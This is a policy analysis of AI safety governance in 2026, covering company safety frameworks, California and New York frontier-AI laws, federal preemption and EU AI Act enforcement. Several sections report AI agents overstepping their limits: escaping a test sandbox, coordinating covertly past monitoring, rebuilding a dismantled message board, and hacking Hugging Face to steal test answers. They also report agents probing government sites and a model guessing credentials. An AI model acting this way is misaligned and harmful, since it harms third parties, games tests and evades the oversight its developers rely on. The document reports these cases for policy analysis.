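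Amodei defended the company's strategy in his essay of 30 November. He conceded "a real tension" in it, because being in the lead gives Anthropic more influence over other companies but also speeds up the whole field. He still thought stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, but he called for a slower pace and for laws requiring risk assessments, audits and evaluators who work inside companies with an employee's access. Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators voluntarily.

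The same day, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic therefore paused within a year of dropping its promise to do so, which counts against the view that the February change meant it would never stop for safety. The pause doesn't restore the promise, since Anthropic can end it whenever it likes. It is also weak evidence of what the company would do if stopping were expensive, since its shares jumped on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

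### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI provides better evidence that a company's own rules can affect what it does. In August 2026, it said it "cannot rule out" that Astra, an unreleased model, had critical cyber capabilities. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was slowing the model's development as a result. "Critical" is the highest threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and requires safeguards during development as well as at release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave a second reason for the slowdown, an incident in which the company's AI agents had attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a startup that hosts AI models.

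A larger pause followed in September, after OpenAI disclosed that agents searching federal websites had gone beyond their instructions. In one case, agents found information freely available from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that OpenAI would resume training "only when we are confident" that it had more safeguards. OpenAI later said the pause covered training and evaluation of its most capable models, lasted from 20 September to 1 October, and came after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

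Condon described the halt as a decision made within hours of a disclosure on Friday 25 September, but OpenAI says it began five days earlier. The two accounts may refer to different steps in the same response. Either way, people outside the company had to rely on OpenAI to tell them when the halt began, what caused it and whether the conditions for ending it had been met.

The pause did lead to new rules. On 28 September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns by trial and error. Ideally, each document would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long written them. Under a threshold policy,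 work continues unless tests find a danger. Requiring a safety case instead puts the burden of proof on the developer, who must stop unless someone can argue convincingly that the work is safe. OpenAI admitted that it could not yet make this argument as rigorously for AI as engineers can for a reactor.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes safeguards for three stages: research, use by the company's staff, and release to customers. A model must pass a review before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. An outside inspector could check these measures, unlike most of the promises in the 2023 frameworks.

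OpenAI's pause lasted only eleven days and came under public pressure after embarrassing incidents. The August slowdown is more impressive because a threshold OpenAI had written in advance contributed to it. But the company invoked that threshold only when it already had to explain the Hugging Face attack. A stronger test would be whether a company stops because of its own framework when nothing has gone wrong in public and a rival is about to overtake it.

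### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed President Trump's White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is his administration's name for AI in general. Trump had earlier said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight, including internal and external audits and scrutiny by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering whether to give the agreement legal force.

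In early December the companies and the administration agreed on deadlines. According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, by 31 December each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety, and announce how it will introduce controls that stop models from reaching computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by then.

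Government backing addresses some of the reasons Anthropic's promise failed. All six companies commit to the same tasks by the same dates, so none falls behind its competitors by hiring an auditor first. The deadlines are public and simple enough for a journalist to check. A company that breaks its commitment would also offend an administration that decides on chip exports and government contracts, which may worry it more than a critical report from a nonprofit.

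The accord is still voluntary, and its milestones don't include a level of danger at which a company must stop. Each company sets its own minimum standards and hires its own auditor, who may hesitate to upset a client. The audits could become strict if the White House publishes the findings or makes the accord law, but they could also become a formality that companies cite when they argue against legislation. The 2023 commitments to the Biden White House also had government backing, and on average companies could show that they had done only about half of what they had promised.

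By the earlier yardstick, the accord has an excellent chance of adoption, since companies have already signed it, but its effect on risk is probably small. That effect depends heavily on details that will be settled in the next few months, such as what the auditors may see and who they report to. A few capable people in the internal teams, the audit firms or the White House task force could greatly influence those details, and much more easily now than after the first round of audits sets a precedent.

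### Taking a governance job at an AI company

How well AI companies have kept their promises affects whether people who worry about AI should work for them. 80,000 Hours counted policy jobs at these companies among its reasons for ranking governance above technical research. The argument for taking such jobs is that a few companies make many of the most important decisions, often before outsiders know a decision is needed. Someone has to write the thresholds, judge the safety cases and tell executives who are eager to release a model that it isn't ready.

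Employees have more influence when company rules support their objections. Before February 2026, a member of Anthropic's policy staff who thought the safeguards were inadequate could point to a public promise to pause. Under version 3.0 of the safety policy, that person has to persuade colleagues on the merits, and they can reply that a rival is about to release a similar model. OpenAI has instead strengthened its reviewers' position by giving them a formal opportunity to object before a model moves to the next stage. Applicants would do well to ask who can stop a release and whether anyone has done so.

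Soares makes the opposing case in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). Leaders of AI companies say they can't stop the race but can run it more safely than their competitors. Soares is unsure whether that could ever justify building something that threatens everyone's life. But he argues that anyone who takes on that responsibility must also do everything they can to change the circumstances that make the race seem unavoidable, and he thinks Anthropic's leaders have not done so. On this view, a governance employee helps a company look responsible while the company makes the situation worse.

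Invented numbers can give a very rough estimate of how much one employee speeds up the race. Suppose a company of 5,000 people brings dangerous AI forward by six months. An average employee's share is about 53 minutes. If a governance employee adds one percentage point to the chance that the company delays a risky model by two weeks, the expected delay is more than three hours. The job then looks worthwhile, provided the company's delay slows the whole field. If rivals move ahead, as Anthropic argued when it dropped the pause clause, most of the benefit disappears.

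The calculation also treats the employee as average, but a safety expert's reputation may help a company more than an engineer's hours of work. The signatories of the November statement complained about this use of "safety branding". Amodei's story about recruits partly supports their complaint, because if responsible practices attract talented people, they also help the company build more powerful models.

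Employees may also become less willing or less able to criticise their employer. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, alleges that Anthropic's severance agreements contained concealed non-disparagement clauses, and that the company backed down only after a public outcry over similar clauses at OpenAI. Leaving can still draw attention to a problem. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in 2026. When Anderson Cooper asked Amodei that September whether AI could kill all humans, Amodei, according to Soares, changed the subject to Coxon and insisted that Coxon's concerns were not mainly about Anthropic. Coxon denied this almost immediately, which an insider who had given up the right to speak could not have done.

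In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) suggests that much of the disagreement comes from different views of how hard AI safety is. He argues that the company looks good to people who think safety mainly requires competence and concern, and inadequate to people who think the problem is much harder than that. Someone in the first group has good reason to apply for a job there, while someone in the second would probably do more as an outside auditor or by working on a law that binds all the companies.

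## California's vetoed bill and the state laws that followed

Congress has passed no law aimed at frontier models, so states have passed all the American laws that bind their developers. California's legislature acted first, passing SB 1047 in the Assembly on 28 August 2024 and in the Senate the next day (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, then signed a weaker bill, SB 53, a year later. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and Illinois has since enacted a similar law, SB 315.

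### What the three texts require

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both California bills, and Assemblymember Alex Bores wrote New York's. The last column shows the RAISE Act as amended in March 2026.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | RAISE Act (in force from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million | developers above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | as in SB 53 |
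| Before release | test the model, take reasonable care, hold back a model that poses an unreasonable risk | publish a safety framework and a transparency report | as in SB 53 |
| Ability to shut the model down | required | not required | not required |
| Outside audit | every year | none | none |
| Incident reports | within 72 hours | within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | within 72 hours |
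| Whistleblower protection | employees and contractors | mainly employees who work on safety risks | none specific to AI |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

SB 1047 covered developers based on what they spent on training, while SB 53 relies mostly on their revenue. Under SB 53, developers who reach only the compute threshold have to publish a high-level transparency report, according to a September 2025 analysis by the California State Assembly. A laboratory with billions from investors and nothing on sale would therefore escape most of the law while it trained a frontier model. In New York's RAISE Act, legislators originally combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a $100 million compute cost, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations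 (RAISE Act)*. An amendment switched to revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

The biggest concession was dropping the limit on release. SB 1047 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did $500 million of damage. SB 53 instead requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks (those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage). But the Assembly's analysts pointed out that the bill sets no particular standard for these disclosures, so developers need only explain "whether and how" they manage the risks. A company could lawfully release a dangerous model if its framework allowed this and it described the risks honestly.

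The requirement for outside audits stayed in SB 53 longer. The draft described in the California State Assembly's July 2025 analysis still required annual audits, starting in 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow, but the requirement was gone by September. Winshell's *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (2025) attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry. Late amendments also narrowed the protection for whistleblowers, according to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025). An engineer who doesn't work on safety but discovers a hidden danger may have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

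The penalties shrank even more. For a model trained with $1 billion of compute, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $100 million for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million, a thousandth of that compute cost. A fine that small is unlikely to make a frontier developer change a release date, although being found in violation might worry its customers and insurers.

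New York's bill went through similar bargaining. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) recounts Governor Kathy Hochul's objection that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed it only after legislators agreed to amend it. The version they passed in June 2025 would also have banned releases that posed an unreasonable risk. The final version closely follows California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), but New York kept the 72-hour deadline and gave its Department of Financial Services broad power to write rules.

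### Why Newsom signed the second bill

In his veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, which "could give the public a false sense of security", as KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports. SB 53, which he accepted, differs mainly in what it requires of large companies. Its coverage can't be why he accepted it, because it starts from the same compute threshold and then exempts companies with low revenue from most of its duties.

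Opposition to the first bill was also unusually strong. Mission Local reports that eight of California's representatives in Congress wrote to Newsom calling the bill's concerns "hypothetical", and that OpenAI's leaders also opposed it. After the veto, Newsom commissioned a report from a group of academics, who proposed a "trust but verify" approach in which companies would design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and the government would check. This gave Newsom a policy he could present as his own. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, his signing statement described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states while there was no federal framework.

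A serious argument for the lighter law, SB 53, is that it is meant to produce evidence that later laws can use. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi, 2026), argues that AI changes so quickly that legislators who act early may entrench rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. If policies tend to stay in force once adopted, it makes sense to delay writing a detailed standard into statute, but this strategy works only if the evidence reaches the state.

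### The attack that California's law missed

The first big case for SB 53's incident reporting rules came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from an internal test of hacking ability, reached the internet through a previously unknown software flaw, and broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part in the attack, according to Mission Local. On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting.

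Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain how this could happen. SB 53 lists four kinds of reportable incident, and three of them require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to a catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. KQED's reporters thought the law plainly excluded the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena thought this was debatable, since OpenAI had set out to measure hacking skill and had not planned for an escape, but doubted that the attack would meet the catastrophic-risk condition.

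It usually takes an investigation to tell whether an incident meets conditions like these, but a report is meant to start that investigation. New York and Illinois copied California's definition of a reportable incident word for word, so their laws have the same gap.

Wiener says SB 1047 would have covered the attack. That is plausible, because the bill's definition of an incident included a model acting without a user's request, even if nobody was hurt. But the incident also had to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI's lawyers could have made much the same objection. The lost audits may have mattered more. OpenAI let two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, investigate, but it limited them to an 18-day period, although it had noticed irregular activity weeks earlier. They also agreed not to assess how well its safeguards had worked. An auditor legally required to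 check those safeguards could hardly have accepted such terms.

The law has produced other results, most of them modest. Large developers must now have a framework, and breaking it is a violation. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had broken its framework by releasing a coding model without the required safeguards. OpenAI replied that the framework did not require them for that release. Before 2026 such a dispute would have concerned only the company's reputation. But a company may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons, so Anthropic was free to drop its promise to pause.

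Companies report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, but the number of reports is not public. The office's first anonymised summary is due in 2027. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the attack, but California does not appear to have fined anyone under SB 53. The law probably makes it harder for a company to neglect its framework quietly, but it would not have stopped OpenAI from running the test and will not stop a company from releasing a model.

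Still, the attack, an accident that injured nobody, made California's politicians more willing to act on ideas from the two-year-old bill. In August OpenAI asked the state to toughen its law, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports. In September Newsom ordered new safety rules that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In November his office announced next steps on mandatory standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). On 7 December, Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill on safety standards and enforcement, described in *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026).

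Arnold and Llerena suggest that a revised law might require companies to report unexpected model behaviour and security failures even when nobody was harmed, and to tell the government more about models they use only internally. It might also let agencies adjust the list of reportable incidents as they learn which ones matter. New York's regulator may be able to do some of this through its own rules, which would make a job there in 2027 more influential than people would expect from its title.

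### Preemption

Federal preemption, meaning a federal law or order that overrides state laws, could still undo all of this work. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that by that November, Republicans in Congress were looking for another way to pass such a ban. President Trump then tried to block state AI laws without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes his executive order of 11 December 2025, which told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also cut off some broadband funding to states whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous".

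The president can't repeal a state law, so the order depends on judges agreeing that a state has overstepped. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would override laws like Colorado's AI Act where they conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law.

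Legal threats can still weaken state laws without a court ruling. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a weaker law that relies mainly on notices. But ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the order.

A moderate proposal poses the greater threat to SB 53. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on developers for risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. Those are the subjects of SB 53 and the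 RAISE Act, and California might want to restore the audit requirement it gave up in 2025.

In November Trahan called for "floor preemption" instead, which would let states keep laws that protect people more than the federal one does. That test would be hard to apply. It isn't obvious, for example, whether a 72-hour deadline for a short list of incidents protects people more than a 15-day deadline for a long one.

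Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*), which makes a law that simply wipes out state rules less likely. But Trump can veto anything stricter, and in March 2026 his administration asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". A stalemate is quite possible and would leave the state laws in force.

### The money in the 2026 elections

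Two networks of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, fought over AI regulation in 2026. Leading the Future, whose donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light rules and one national standard. Public First, with substantial backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs spent a total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

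Their most expensive fight was over Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Leading the Future, which is funded by industry donors, spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost to Micah Lasher in June. It's hard to say what either side's spending achieved, because Bores lost with almost twice as much spent for him as against him, and Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

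In the November elections, Leading the Future mostly backed candidates in safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. But about $170 million of the $250 million came from the crypto industry, so the count is weak evidence about the effect of AI money alone. Most Republicans backed by either AI network lost, which suggests that a national swing to the Democrats explains much of the result.

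Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, and Graham's opponent called her "Data Center Darline". Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, says this anger helped shape key races. The anger is a weak mandate for rules on catastrophic risk, since people can object to a data centre near their home without caring what its computers do. But state legislators probably have less reason than before to fear that regulating AI will lead to millions of dollars in spending against them.

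### A few people and three states

In California, outside groups can formally sponsor a bill, which usually means proposing it, helping to draft it and recruiting supporters. SB 53 had three sponsors, according to a California Legislature analysis: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Encode, which had three full-time employees in 2025, had also sponsored SB 1047 and is now sponsoring Bauer-Kahan's new bill with the Secure AI Project. The sponsors' text for SB 53 became law in California and supplied much of the law in New York and Illinois, so a small number of people had a great deal of influence.

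The sponsors had much less control over what stayed in the bill. They got audits into the draft of SB 53 but could not keep them there. They also can't take all the credit for the final version, because Newsom's academics supplied its central idea and another legislator might have written a transparency bill after the veto. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have sped up state policy by roughly two years. If that is right, SB 1047's supporters narrowly missed a result much more valuable than the one they achieved.

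Very few people understand these laws, as the later careers of the contributors to *Trust but Verify* show. One now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, which has to carry out SB 53. Another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI, both of which have to obey the law. A single expert who chooses the state agency over a company could noticeably improve the agency's understanding of the information it receives.

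States also move faster than Congress. Wiener went from a veto to a signed law in a year, and RAND's panel also judged state action more feasible than federal action. Federal preemption would cancel this advantage only if it were very likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state bill has a 60% chance of passing and an equally strong federal bill has a 10% chance. If passed, either would reduce risk by about the same amount, because nearly all the leading American developers operate in California and they seldom keep separate safety practices for each state. The federal bill would have the higher expected value only if the chance of the federal government overriding the state law were above 83%.

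State legislation compares less favourably for measures that states can't manage. Arnold and Llerena observe that states often lack the resources, expertise and political legitimacy to deal with national security, and no state can control chip exports or negotiate with China. State bills may also prompt Congress to pass a law that replaces them. If that law is as strong as theirs, the state work will have been useful as a model for national rules, but a weaker law could leave the country with less protection than if Congress had not acted.

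State experience can also lead to federal work. In November, San Francisco elected Wiener to Nancy Pelosi's seat in Congress (CBS News, *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*, 2026). He will take office in January, in time to debate the bill that could override SB 53.

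## The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models

The European Union already has much of what California's legislators gave up. Its AI Act lets regulators test a frontier model themselves, order its developer to withdraw it, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and their first large test is an attack that OpenAI had disclosed twelve days earlier, in which its agents broke into Hugging Face.

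Lawmakers originally meant the Act to cover only uses of AI. They added the underlying models after ChatGPT appeared, as Bertuzzi (2026) recounts in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*

### From a compute threshold to a code

The Act has two tiers of duties for general-purpose models. Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also protect the model from theft, report serious incidents, and assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, including harm from weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control.

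The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. inno3's *Open source and AI* counts about a dozen developers with models above that threshold. A developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can classify a model below the threshold as having systemic risk. That power matters for capable models trained with relatively little compute, such as DeepSeek's V3, which used about a third of the threshold amount.

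"Assess and reduce systemic risk" is not an instruction an engineer can follow. The Code of Practice, which the Commission endorsed in 2025, breaks it into steps. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to the upper tier. Under it, a company agrees to:

- write a safety framework that defines which risks it would accept
- test the model for those risks, usually with outside evaluators as well as its own staff
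- go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable
- send a report on the model to the Commission's AI Office, normally before release
- report serious incidents, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and two days if critical infrastructure is disrupted

The third step is a rule about when to stop. Anthropic removed such a rule from its policy in February 2026, and neither SB 53 nor the White House Accord contains one. Each company still defines acceptable risk for itself, so the rule could turn out to be loose. But the AI Office can ask for the evidence behind a company's judgment, and the company can't escape the Act by rewriting its framework. The reporting rule is also broader than California's, since a cybersecurity breach can be reportable even if nobody is hurt.

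Signing the code is voluntary. By mid-September 2025, 27 companies had signed, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Gulf News' *AI law kicks in* reports that Meta called the rules "legally questionable".

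Meta still has to obey the Act, but it must show that it does by means other than the code. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, notes that companies outside the code can expect more requests for information, and more detailed ones. Companies that sign therefore get somewhat lighter supervision. But a company that has accepted the code's reading of a vague duty will find it harder to argue in court that the duty requires less, so Meta's refusal may have been a reasonable legal bet.

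### What the AI Office can do

Christoph describes three powers the AI Office can use in turn. It can demand documents and information. If those are insufficient, it can evaluate the model, appoint independent experts to help, and require access to the source code. If it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can order the company to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability or recall it.

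The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million, hundreds of times SB 53's maximum. A lawyer at Sidley Austin told The Next Web that refusing to answer or blocking an evaluation is itself an offence.

Before August, the Commission could ask AI companies for information or access to their models but couldn't compel them to provide it. It spent months seeking access to Mythos, an Anthropic model with dangerous hacking skills, before the company agreed in June to share it. The AI Office sent its first compulsory questions on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler, who has represented providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision had been "very cooperative" until then. In the new questions,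 the AI Office assumed that companies had used the time to prepare.

### The agents that escaped

Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the agents took tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. Küsters' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* summarises a fuller account that two OpenAI employees gave at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. Separate copies of a model had turned an internal tool for distributing software into a message board, where one copy posted a working exploit and others reused it. OpenAI reset the board and fixed the flaws that had allowed it, but a model that was still running rebuilt it within two days, and the renewed sharing led to the break-in.

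OpenAI's monitoring missed all this. The models' written reasoning seems to have included passages acknowledging that the actions were illegitimate, but the system did not flag them among millions of records. The activity was discovered about two months later, when unusually heavy traffic caused an outage.

On 31 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations during testing. In September, Google reported that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test, partly by guessing credentials. Joana Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the model treated the credentials as within the scope of the test. Anthropic and Google had both signed the code.

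The Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of July, according to Foo in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Commission later asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

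On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, adds that the investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the companies' replies. So far, nobody has found that either company broke the law.

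### Does the Act cover testing?

Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before its developer puts it on the market or into service. Lawmakers included the exemption to avoid discouraging research. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews' reporting.

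Küsters reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. The duty to report serious incidents applies to providers of models already on the market, but he describes the model that attacked Hugging Face as unreleased. If he is right, this gap will keep causing problems, because companies run their most demanding tests before release. He points out that independent aviation investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial flights.

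A Commission official answered that the AI Office won't enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Commission officials compare this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. This reading makes good sense as policy, but it is hard to find support for it in the Act's text. Nobody supplied the escaped agents to a customer, so it is hard to argue that OpenAI had put them on the market. The exemption does exclude "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as a planned trial outside the laboratory, which doesn't describe an escape well.

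The Commission may do better with a narrower argument. DIGITAL SME's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe. The exemption covers only work done before release, so it may not protect tests of Sol. Article 55 also requires providers of systemic-risk models to deal with risks from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment. OpenAI could reply that the unreleased model caused most of the damage. The dispute would then depend on logs that only OpenAI has.

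The attack took place in July, after the duties began to apply in August 2025 but before the Commission could fine anyone. This timing may be one reason for the questions about what the companies have changed since.

A related dispute is whether the Act covers models that a company uses internally and never sells. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that it may. Apollo Research, which evaluates frontier models, found several ways to read the Act as covering them but calls the question open. The answer will matter more if companies keep their strongest models for their own research.

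A court may never decide whether the Act covers a company's tests. A company under investigation can offer commitments, such as stricter containment and outside checks on its test environments, and the Commission can make them legally binding and close the case. That would probably reduce risk sooner than a long lawsuit over Article 2(8), but the next company could still argue that the Act doesn't cover its tests. Küsters suggests that the Commission issue guidance, or use the code, to explain how companies should report incidents in testing.

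### The Brussels effect

The "Brussels effect" is the tendency of EU rules to change what companies do worldwide. The usual example is the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* explains that many multinational companies found it easier to follow one strict standard everywhere than a different one in each country. If the AI Act worked the same way, people working on it in Brussels could affect models released outside the EU.

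The most quoted evidence comes from the Thomson Reuters Foundation, which examined 2,973 companies. Hajdari (2026), in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, reports that 47% of the companies citing the Act in their disclosures are headquartered outside the EU. But only 13% of the sample had any formal AI governance framework, and 53% of those cited the Act. These figures imply that about 96 companies outside the EU, or 3% of the sample, cited it. Many of them probably sell in Europe and have to obey the Act anyway, and citing a law is much easier than changing how a product works.

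Frontier developers are a better place to look for the rules' effects, since there are only about a dozen of them. Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans a tool for detecting its watermarked text, OpenAI publishes summaries of its training data, and even Meta said it would adopt watermarking tools. Most of these changes concern transparency and have little to do with catastrophic risk. The benefits of safety tests could spread beyond the EU more easily, because a company that has tested a model for the EU already knows the results when it releases the same model elsewhere.

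But a company can release a model in other countries before releasing it in the EU. Bertuzzi expects some advanced models to reach Europe a few weeks late while developers finish their compliance work. In that case the Act would delay access for European customers without making anyone else safer during those weeks.

Most other governments have not copied the Act. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* found that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks, and that Peru had laws that may lack the oversight to make them work. The state laws in California and New York resemble the EU's code, but GovAI traces both the laws and the code to the companies' own safety frameworks, so the resemblance is weak evidence of European influence.

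The incidents of 2026 count against a strong Brussels effect on safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all promised to assess and control the risks of their models, and all three lost control of agents during tests. But the Commission could not fine them at the time, so a fair test has to look at what companies do from now on. If they tighten containment, it will be hard to tell whether they did so because of the Act or because they were embarrassed that their agents had hacked other companies.

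### Cost, delay and the pressure to loosen the rules

Technology companies complain that the Act makes them spend money on lawyers instead of engineers. This complaint is more convincing for small companies facing the Act's rules on uses of AI than for the few frontier developers with systemic-risk duties, which can easily afford compliance staff. Delays in getting new models may do Europeans more harm than compliance spending, especially if a few weeks become several months.

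The Commission has partly accepted the industry's argument. In November 2025, it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would ease compliance, according to Morgan Lewis' *The New Rules of AI* (2025). Rules for high-risk uses such as education and biometrics, once due in August 2026, now start in December 2027, and those for AI in physical products start in August 2028. The rules for general-purpose models kept their original date. The signs that the Act will last are mixed, because these rules survived a deregulatory push but the Commission has shown that it will postpone major parts of its own law.

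American pressure may be harder to resist. President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July under a separate competition law. A large fine on OpenAI or Anthropic could bring a similar threat, so EU officials may prefer to accept commitments from companies rather than fine them, even when they have a good case.

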